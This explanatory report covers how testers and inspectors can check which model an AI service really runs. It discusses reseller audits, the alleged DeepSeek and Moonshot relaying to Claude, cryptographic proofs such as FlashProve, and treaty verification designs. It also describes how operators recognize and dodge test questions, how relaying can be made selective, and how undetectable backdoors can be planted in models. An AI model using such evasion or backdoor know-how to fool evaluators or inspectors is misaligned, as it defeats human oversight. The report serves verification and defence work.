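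Many test questions are easy to recognize. Tian trained a simple text classifier on thousands of real user messages and 407 test questions of four kinds, such as questions about the model's identity and requests for random numbers. It recognized 98% of the test questions and mistook 1% of the real messages for tests. When Tian left one kind of question out of the training, the classifier recognized 60% of the identity questions, 4% of the random-number requests and none of the knowledge-boundary questions. After seeing a single example of the missing kind, it could recognize random-number requests and 40% of the knowledge-boundary questions. It recognized none of the 320 ordinary messages that Tian used to test Lineup on open models as tests.

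A similar problem has come up outside language models. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that regulators used in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. This made the regulators' searches poor evidence of what other users saw.

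Godinot and colleagues also calculated what a tester gains by hiding the test. They studied fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a classifier favors one group of people. If an operator alters m of n answers, and the auditor already knows the right answers to k randomly chosen ones, the chance of catching at least one change is about

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

The formula for partial substitution applies again, with m/n as the share. In a known test of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, an operator could hide a one-point difference by altering two answers. An auditor who knew five of the right answers would catch this about 2.5% of the time. If the operator must answer a much larger set and can't tell which cases count, it has to alter far more answers. In experiments on three datasets, using a larger set often roughly doubled the chance of detection. However, the protocol needs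 the operator's cooperation, and Godinot and colleagues didn't use it to identify a model.

### Choosing requests and repeating the test

A customer with only query access can get a similar benefit by saving ordinary requests and their replies, picking some at random afterward, and sending only those requests to the reference. The operator couldn't have treated them differently, because the customer chose them after the service replied. The share of substituted replies in the sample should match the share in the customer's traffic, apart from chance. Waiting too long to collect the reference answers could cause false alarms, which Tian found after a few days.

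The drawback is that ordinary requests may reveal little. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, Zhu and colleagues' rank test had a power, averaged over all shares, of 0.39 on real chat messages, 0.30 on math problems and 0.14 on coding tasks. Detecting such small changes may require more sensitive questions, which are often easier for the operator to recognize. Zhu and colleagues also say they haven't tested their method, even with natural prompts, against an operator who knows how it works.

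Special questions are most useful while they are secret. Fang and colleagues advise testers to keep their questions private and change them between tests. Tian's results suggest that new wording alone may not be enough, since one example can give away a whole kind of question. The same applies to the secret questions in a weight watermark. Secrecy also doesn't help if a substitute's answers are similar enough to pass on every question of that kind.

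Passing a test covers only the period in which the test ran, so a tester who relies on a service has to keep testing. The formula for partial substitution also applies when a substitute runs only some of the time. If it runs on one day in ten, tests on 29 randomly chosen days have a 95% chance of including at least one of those days, as long as the operator doesn't know when the tests will happen. Each test still needs enough requests to detect the substitute.

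Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate would have a 93% chance of flagging an honest service at least once a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test would reduce that chance to about 5%, but each test would then miss more substitutes. Combining the data into one larger test can work better. In the hardest short-reply setting for *API-TAIL*, two separate tests of 200 requests would have a 55% chance of detecting a 10% share at least once, while one test of 400 detected it 62% of the time and could raise only one false alarm.

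When a service fails a test, Fang and colleagues recommend treating the result as a reason to investigate, by repeating the test with new private questions and asking the provider for its logs.

### Differences that no query test can find

Some differences between models would escape a tester who could send many queries and disguise them perfectly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a company that trains a model for a client and wants secret control over some of its outputs. They proved that, for any training method, the company could deliver an altered model that no efficient query test can distinguish from an honestly trained one.

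Let h be the honestly trained model and h′ the altered one. A test A sends questions to one of them, chooses each question in light of the earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects the model. The theorem says that

|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h′]| ≤ ε(n)

where n is a number that sets the strength of the cryptography, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Even a tester who could query both models would have no practical way to find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

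Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for models that output a category or a number, not for models that write text. Despite the theorem, a tester with enough good questions can detect a cheap substitute, because a smaller model answers many ordinary questions differently. In the theorem, the original and altered models agree on practically every input that anyone without the secret would try, so most customers would notice no difference. The result matters more to a safety evaluator, who may worry about harmful behavior that appears only on rare inputs. An altered model could match the evaluated one on every question the evaluator asks.

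Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that someone with the weights and enough labeled examples can reconstruct the hidden rule if it entered the model only through the labels in its training data. The proof doesn't cover a company that sets the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, in their general result, reading the weights may expose the alteration. For two simpler kinds of model, they proved under further cryptographic assumptions that even a tester with all the weights and the training data couldn't detect the alteration.

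## What have checks of real AI services found?

In an experiment, researchers know which model is running, so they can count a method's mistakes. Someone checking a commercial service doesn't know, and can be sure of the result only if the operator or another insider confirms it. Insiders have confirmed results in a few cases since 2024, but other cases remain disputed or unconfirmed.

### Three disputes in 2024

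People who downloaded miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model mentioned earlier, noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. The resemblance suggested a leak, but someone could also have trained another model on Mistral's answers. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, writing that the model was a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Outsiders had no way to check the watermark, so the confirmation rested on his word, though he had little reason to invent an embarrassing leak.

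In May 2024, a group that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, as their own work. Critics found that its code and configuration nearly matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model. The Chinese developers then tried a test that needed only the model's answers. They had trained MiniCPM to read characters on ancient bamboo strips, using images they had labeled themselves and never released. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made many of the same mistakes. The characters served as secret test questions, although the developers hadn't planned them as a watermark. Two members of the group later apologized.

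The dispute over Reflection 70B in September 2024 ended less clearly. Matt Shumer, who ran the startup OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world, but testers who downloaded the weights got much lower scores than he had reported. Shumer then gave some of them access to a private API, where the model did better. Users of the API reported that the model called itself Claude and that the word "Claude" sometimes vanished from its answers. They concluded that the API was passing requests to Anthropic's model and filtering out its name. Sahil Chaudhary, Shumer's collaborator, denied using Claude or any such filter. Anthropic's records could have settled the question, but they never became public.

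### An audit of resellers

In these disputes, outsiders could examine published weights, but customers who use closed models through a reseller see only the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited what it calls shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it, and don't disclose where they send their customers' requests.

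The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, looked for resellers that other scientists were already using. They started with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences that had public code. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for other code that contained the same web addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new resellers. They found 17 in total, whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the resellers, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

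The researchers tested only three of the 17 resellers, which they call A, E and H. They chose these for their popularity, public access and range of models, and they don't extend the results to the other 14. All three sold the same eight models, so the researchers checked 24 combinations of reseller and model between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap to recognize the model in each combination, with the developer's official API as a reference. The table shows which model LLMmap returned.

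| Model sold | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | Match |
| GPT-5 mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek V3 | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
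| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

LLMmap named the wrong model in 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%. In three others it named the right model, but the answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the stored profile as the official API's answers were.

The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' equality test on questions from up to four benchmarks. The test rejected equality with the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for reseller A, 14 of 22 for H and 7 of 22 for E. If every reseller had been honest and the test had worked as intended, it would have rejected equality in about three.

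### How certain the reseller findings are

Zhang and colleagues measured both tests' error rates on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. The equality test wrongly flagged an honest service 4.7% of the time and missed a substitute 18.7% of the time. With a 3% false-positive rate, LLMmap would flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average, so chance can't explain 11 mismatches.

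However, the researchers modeled their three substitutes on patterns they had found at the resellers, and a real reseller may also add a system prompt or change other settings. LLMmap did much worse when Li and colleagues tested it under long system prompts, so the true error rates for the resellers could be much higher than in the controlled test.

Some of the mismatches are also unlikely to be real substitutions. In seven of the 11 cases, LLMmap identified the model as another one from the same developer. Two of those identifications were of a more expensive model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little reason to provide a better model than the customer paid for, so LLMmap may have misidentified a closely related model. In two other cases, it identified DeepSeek-Chat instead of DeepSeek-Reasoner, which are the non-thinking and thinking modes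 of DeepSeek's model. The reseller might have changed a setting rather than the weights, although a customer who paid for reasoning would still not have received it.

The GPT-5 results are the hardest to explain. LLMmap identified the models at resellers A and E as GLM-4 9B, a small open model. But on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model of that size should do far worse. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, which is slightly smaller, it solved 3.3% of the problems. So the math answers probably didn't come from GLM-4 9B. Either LLMmap misidentified the model, perhaps because the real one wasn't on its list, or the resellers sent different requests to different models.

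The evidence is more consistent for the model that reseller H sold as GPT-4o mini, at 9% above OpenAI's price. LLMmap identified it as Qwen2.5 7B, the equality test rejected it on both benchmarks, and it scored far below the official model in math. A customer could easily have missed the swap, because the official GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% on the science test GPQA and Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9%. Only the math problems showed a clear difference, with scores of 14.4% and 3.3%.

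A service can pass a recognition test and still give much worse answers, as three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash did. LLMmap identified the right model at all three, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on Google's API. On legal questions, their accuracy was 40 to 43 percentage points lower. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned off or sharply limited, which would save money. The three resellers had almost identical scores, so they may also have shared a supplier or a faulty setting.

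These differences can also distort safety research. In one test of how well models resist disguised harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk from Google's model.

No reseller has confirmed any of these findings. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change their services during the study. They say a match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. They also don't claim to know whether any reseller intended to deceive its customers, since a reseller may have bought access from a dishonest supplier.

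Paying more didn't protect customers, because a reseller's price didn't predict how much accuracy its customers lost. Some other resellers have since added "model verification passed" badges to their pricing pages, but these are weak evidence unless customers can repeat the test.

### How common substitution is

Fang and colleagues also used their knowledge-boundary questions to check 28 commercial services on six platforms. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the claimed model, and most of those seven sold expensive closed models. If all 28 had served the model they claimed, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged one or two on average, and seven or more only about once in 2,700 audits. At least some of the seven therefore probably differed from the reference, but the result doesn't show which ones.

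The share of services that failed was 46% in the LLMmap results, 25% here, and 35% when Gao and colleagues tested hosts of Llama models in 2024. *API-TAIL* rarely flagged any of 26 ordinary services that offered two open models. Averaging these figures wouldn't give a rate for the whole market, because the researchers chose services differently and some counted a changed setting as a failure while others accepted it. Resellers of closed models did worst, which makes sense because they have the most to gain from a cheap substitute and their customers can't run a reference copy.

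### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Claude

In the best-known case of 2026, outside users argued in July that DeepSeek, which develops its own models, was sending some of its customers' requests to Claude Fable 5. Their only evidence was the answers.

Answers that sound like Claude's are weak evidence that the model is Claude, since a DeepSeek model could have picked up the same style, and even the name, through distillation. The model might also call itself Claude because of the software the customer is using. For example, Anthropic's coding program Claude Code can run with other companies' models, but it sends them instructions that mention Claude by name.

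Accusations of distillation were already common that month. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported on July 23 that researchers thought claims that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had distilled American models lacked evidence. Distillation is a separate charge from relaying, because a distilled model answers customers itself, while a company that relays requests has Claude answer them.

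On September 10, Anthropic accused both companies of both practices in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly to models in Anthropic's Opus series. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so a single account might have looked like an ordinary customer. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts and tries to trace them to one organization.

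Anthropic says DeepSeek was more selective. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text showing that a customer was using certain coding programs, including Claude Code and OpenCode, then tagged those customers and relayed the requests of some of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but that figure covers the whole distillation campaign, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were customer requests.

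If the July posts and Anthropic's report describe the same requests, the users were right about the company behind the substitute but wrong about the model.

### The companies' responses

Neither company confirmed or denied the relaying in the coverage that followed. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry called American accusations of distillation groundless, but that was on September 9, the day before Anthropic published its report, so it wasn't replying to the claims about relaying.

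According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator then began investigating whether the two companies had exposed sensitive user data to Anthropic. The story cites unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven Chinese companies in Anthropic's report but soon focused on these two. As of September 22, regulators had questioned staff at both companies and hadn't decided on any penalty. The investigation shows that the regulator took the accusation seriously, but not that the accusation is true.

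### Evidence from answers and evidence from records

The July users and Anthropic were looking at opposite ends of the same alleged relay.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of DeepSeek or Moonshot | The answers to their own requests | Which model wrote them, and how the company treats other customers |
| Anthropic | Requests that reach Claude, the accounts that send them, and Claude's replies | Requests that the companies answer with their own models |
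| DeepSeek or Moonshot | Every request, where it went, and the reply the customer received | Nothing relevant |

A customer has to infer from the wording of an answer that Claude may have written it. Anthropic knows that Claude wrote the replies in its own records, but it has to infer who sent the requests and what happened to the replies. Identifying the senders is difficult because different companies can use the same network of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts in a network used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It still says it attributes the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence.

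Anthropic also inferred that customers received Claude's replies, but it doesn't explain how. It may have relied on later messages in the same conversation. A relayed follow-up would normally include Claude's earlier reply and the customer's response to it, which would suggest that the customer had read the reply.

The contents of the requests provide further clues. Anthropic describes an engineer who entered internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies while using Kimi, and someone who used DeepSeek to work with data from a Russian government agency. These people could recognize their own requests and confirm part of the account, but they would have to admit to a serious leak.

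Records can also reveal relaying that leaves no trace in the answers. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's replies to customers. An equality test of Xiaomi's service could therefore have correctly passed while Xiaomi was sending customers' data to another company.

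Anthropic's account is an accusation from a competitor. Anthropic published totals and examples, but no request logs that outsiders could check. Even complete logs from Anthropic could show only how many requests the companies relayed, not what share of all their customers' requests this was.

### Why selective relaying is hard to find

If a company chooses which customers' requests to relay, sending more requests may not help a tester. Suppose it relays every request from 1% of its customers and none from the others. A tester with one account has a 1% chance of being relayed, whether the account sends ten requests or 10,000. The tester would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is relayed. If the company instead picked 1% of all requests at random, 300 requests from a single account would give the same chance of at least one being relayed.

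DeepSeek's alleged method would make this harder, because it would relay a request only if it came from particular software. Someone who tested DeepSeek through its website or with a simple script would never have had their questions relayed to Claude, while a programmer using Claude Code might have received Claude's answers all day. The two could have correctly identified the source of their own answers and still reached opposite conclusions about the service.

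A tester who suspects such a rule can send the service the same questions twice, once with the text that identifies the coding program and once with similar text in its place, and run an equality test on the two sets of answers. This doesn't require access to Claude. If the answers differ, the service may be treating users of that program differently, but it could have a harmless reason, such as a system prompt written for programmers. The changed text could also affect the answers directly.

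For a model with open weights, the tester could then run a local copy with the same input and check which set of answers it matches. If the copy matched only the answers without the identifying text, the tester would have good reason to suspect a substitute. But as 林 points out, confirming the source of an online service's answers requires knowing how the service is built and having records of how it handled the requests. In this case DeepSeek and Moonshot hold those records, and the Chinese regulator is better placed than any customer to demand them.

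## What can be established if the operator cooperates with an inspector?

Suppose an inspector has examined the weights of a model that a rival company or state operates. Months later, the inspector wants to know whether the operator's service still runs those weights. The operator agrees to provide some evidence, but the inspector doesn't trust the operator.

The inspector should leave the first visit with a weight commitment. In the simplest version, this is a hash of all the weights, which lets the inspector recognize them later without keeping a copy. If the operator updates the model, the inspector has to examine the new weights and make a new commitment.

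The table lists five kinds of evidence, each of which asks more of the operator or its equipment than the one before.

| Evidence | What a pass shows | What the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recorded during the inspection | The service answers the same questions in the same way | That the operator never learned or recognized the questions |
| A sealed copy of the weights | The service answers new test questions as the copy does | The people and seals that guard the copy |
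| Re-running a sample of logged requests | The inspected weights produced nearly all the logged answers | That the log is complete and the re-run is honest |
| A certificate signed by secure hardware | A protected machine loaded the inspected weights | The chip maker and the machine's physical security |
| A cryptographic proof with each answer | The inspected weights produced that answer | The cryptography and the checking software |

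### Answers recorded during the inspection

The easiest option is to prepare a query test during the visit. The inspector asks the model a set of questions, records the answers, and later asks the service the same questions through an ordinary account.

An inspector with access to the weights can record the probability of each answer, which is more useful than a sample of answers. In the earlier example of a quantized copy that chose a word 52% of the time instead of 50%, a tester needed about 9,800 answers from each model. An inspector who knows the 50% figure needs only about 4,900 from the service. The inspector can also look for questions where answers are nearly tied. These probabilities shift with hardware and server load, so the inspector should measure them under several conditions.

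As with other special questions, this method works only while the questions stay secret. If the inspection took place on the operator's computers, the operator may have logged them, and it will see them in any case during the first test.

### A sealed copy of the weights

With a sealed copy of the model, the inspector can write new questions for every test and use an equality test to compare the deployed model's answers with the copy's. A rival is unlikely to let its weights leave the building, so the copy might stay there on a locked, disconnected computer that both sides guard. The inspector can check the copy against the weight commitment before each use.

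If the operator also lets the inspector choose the random seed, the inspector can use the much more sensitive test described in *DiFR*. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to every token's raw score and taking the highest total:

total for token i = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the raw score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which the seed determines. Suppose "blue" has a score of 2.0 and "green" has 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the inspected model outputs "green". If the service returns "blue", the total for that token is 0.3 short of the highest total. The test averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

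Honest services matched the reference on more than 98% of tokens, despite rounding differences. The test distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took longer to detect, and the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the researchers stored only the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision. They also adjusted a quantized model's temperature so that its text looked as probable as the original's. A test based on token probabilities then failed to detect the quantized model, but the test with a shared seed still detected it.

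The operator could still recognize the test requests and send only those to the inspected model.

### Re-running logged requests

To prevent this, the inspector can check requests that customers have already sent. The operator hashes each request and reply when it answers, and gives the hashes to the inspector. The inspector later picks some at random, and the operator must supply the matching records so that the sealed copy can re-run the requests. The operator can't know which requests the inspector will pick, and if it changes a record afterward, the hash will no longer match.

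The formula for partial substitution applies here too. Suppose that re-running a request always exposes a substitute's reply. An inspector who re-runs 300 logged requests and finds no mismatch can then be 95% confident that the substitute answered less than about 1% of all logged requests. The limit falls to 0.1% with 3,000 checks and 0.03% with 10,000. These limits are the same whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

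For re-running to work this well, the copy has to reproduce honest replies exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that this is possible if the operator avoids certain calculations whose order is unpredictable and records the details that affect rounding: the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divide the work, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the service is running. The inspector doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya's software imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips.

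A substitute model could still write exactly the same words as the inspected model, especially in a short reply. The operator can therefore also save a compressed record of the model's internal activations, which the inspector compares with those from the re-run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such a record, and a later version in *DiFR* detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

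Activation records alone don't show which model wrote the text. The operator could have another model write a reply, then run that reply through the inspected model to produce the expected activations. This wouldn't help an operator who wants to save money, because the inspected model would still have to run, but a rival that wants to hide its use of a different model might still do it.

The inspector also has to trust that the log is complete, because an operator could simply leave out the requests that a substitute answered.

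### Certificates from secure hardware

Some processors can certify which software they are running, so the inspector doesn't have to re-run anything. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how this works for AI services. A customer's request is sent encrypted to a protected machine, and only the software inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies this software. Auditors can compare the certificate with fingerprints of the published source code, and can use public logs to check later what ran on a given day.

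To identify a model, the certified software would also have to hash the weights as it loads them and reject any that don't match the inspector's commitment. The inspector could then check the certificate without seeing the weights or any customer's request.

Companies such as Phala and NEAR AI already sell services that use this hardware, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. These services are mainly meant to keep customers' requests private, but the same certificates could help establish which model is running.

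The inspector has to trust the chip maker and the machine's resistance to tampering. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the guarantees for Nvidia's H100 chip do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the operator is a rival, because the operator keeps the chips in its own building.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that rival states shouldn't rely on such chips, because a state could pressure its own manufacturers or tamper with the supply chain. In one demonstration, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple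 devices. A certificate is therefore more useful to a customer who trusts the chip maker than to a state inspecting its rival.

### FlashProve and proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the inspector check an answer without trusting the operator's chips. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which weights produced an output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a solution to substitution by resellers and tampering by attackers, and says that judgments based on output alone are unreliable.

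FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation is correct which doesn't reveal the private numbers in it. Let x be the request, y the output, w the weights and c the published commitment. The operator proves that it knows some w for which

C(x, w) = y and commit(w) = c

where C is the model's calculation. The inspector sees x, y and c, but never w.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

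A(Br) = Cr

This takes only three million multiplications. If C contains an error and the random numbers come from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

A zkSNARK uses more elaborate random checks that also hide the weights. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve starts from an interactive proof, in which a checker asks questions, and uses hash functions to turn it into a file that anyone can check. In such systems, a hash of the operator's earlier messages determines the random choices, so the operator can't pick ones that would hide an error.

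The procedure has three steps:

1. **Commitment.** The operator processes the weights once and publishes the commitment. This takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
2. **Proof.** After the model has answered, a graphics processor (GPU) produces a proof for each request. It handles requests in batches and loads the weights one section at a time, so that a large model fits on one chip.
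3. **Check.** The inspector downloads the commitment once, along with a proof for each request. An ordinary processor then checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the output.

The proof shows that an answer came from the model the inspector examined only if the inspector computed the commitment from that model's weights or watched the operator do so. Otherwise, the operator could commit to a different model and produce valid proofs for that one.

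Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The figures below come from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100, 24 requests per batch | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proving speed on one H100, one request at a time | About 17 tokens a second |
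| Size of the commitment that the inspector downloads | About 6.5 MB |
| Size of each proof | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | Roughly 70 to 95 times as much |

The speed of 110 tokens a second includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. A batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each took about 221 seconds, or roughly nine seconds per request. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026), each proof verified only one token calculated from that context. Proving every token of a 500-token answer separately would take about 77 minutes of GPU time and produce more than 9 GB of proofs.

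FlashProve has other limits that keep it from proving the ordinary answers of most commercial services. The context can't exceed 1,024 tokens, while commercial models handle much longer conversations. The model has to use integer arithmetic, so its outputs may differ slightly from those of the usual version. FlashProve also supports only greedy decoding (a temperature of 0).

The inspector must also trust the checking software. Because Claude helped build the system and its choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. FlashProve includes a slow checker in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

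Nobody has formally verified the program that creates the proofs. A bug in it shouldn't let a false proof past a correct checker, but it could reveal information about the weights. The operator therefore has reason to worry about this program, and the inspector about the checker.

### Earlier proofs and cheaper schemes

FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. The only previous proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same number. The next table adds figures from Cankaya, *DiFR* and noze for other systems.

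| System | Model | Time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | A model with 81 million weights | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2 7B | About 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens on an A100 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens a second on an H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens a second on an H100 |

Attestable, a startup, published its figure in August 2026 and described it as an early result. Its system also uses integer arithmetic for matrix multiplication, but it accepts up to 16,000 tokens of context.

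Estimates of how long it takes to prove an answer depend on how many output tokens each proof is assumed to cover. *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days for zkLLM to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token. Cankaya assumes that one proof can cover the whole answer, because a model that reads a finished answer calculates its predictions for every position in a single pass. On that assumption, the same answer takes about 13 minutes to prove.

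Some earlier work had goals close to the inspector's. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed proofs that a set of evaluation results came from one fixed set of private weights. This could help if the operator won't let an inspector see the weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed the proofs in *zkGPT* to catch providers that secretly serve smaller models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) combined smaller proofs into larger ones without a trusted setup, a preparatory step that someone could corrupt.

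Other researchers accept weaker guarantees because full cryptographic proofs require so much extra computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes lighter proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on methods that let an operator run a model without reading the request, such as computing on encrypted data. An operator that can't read requests should also find it harder to recognize a test. But these privacy methods add considerable overhead, so this approach best suits services that already need them.

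According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, proving which version of a model is running appears commercially useful and feasible with current methods.

### A design for rival states

Cankaya's *System Overview*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, combines several of these methods. It is meant for an agreement between states that expect each other to cheat if they can do so unnoticed. The system works as follows:

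1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They send the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data.
3. The data go to an isolated room in the operator's data center. At least three computers re-run the requests there, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party.
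4. The computers compare their results and release a verdict only if they agree. If there is no problem, the verdict may contain nothing more than the hashes they checked.

The taps record traffic whether or not the operator reports it, so they capture what incomplete logs miss. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Glass splitters copy everything the inspector's devices send out, so the operator can check that the devices aren't leaking its secrets. The splitters contain no electronics, and both sides can examine them under a microscope.

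The computers in the isolated room may use fast AI chips that the inspector doesn't trust. A simpler, trusted device sends these chips the request but not the operator's claimed result, then compares their result with the claimed one. This way, a sabotaged chip can't just copy the claimed result.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a substitute model, a false record or a technical fault, so the two sides must investigate. Cankaya warns that a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions, but that an inspector who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The draft calls for testing to learn which faults are common and for an agreed procedure to resolve disputes.

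Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. Even slow proofs might be practical, because the inspector checks only a sample. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, and uses zkLLM's proving speed for a model with 13 billion weights.

| GPUs that produce proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs a day | Largest share of violations consistent with a clean day, at 95% confidence |
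|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | About 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | About 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | About 108,000 | 0.0028% |

Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs to produce the same number of proofs. FlashProve could considerably reduce the computing power needed. At nine seconds per proof, one H100 could produce about 9,400 proofs a day, although each would check only one token.

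With 17 billion requests a day, a limit of 0.028% still leaves room for almost 5 million daily violations. That might be acceptable if a violation means that a cheaper model answered a customer. It would be less reassuring if a few thousand requests to a forbidden model could do serious harm.

Much of the design is also untested. It depends on guards, cameras and shielding to stop the operator from routing data around the taps, and some of its components do not exist yet. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The draft includes a request for outside experts to point out mistakes.

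### The case for and against query tests

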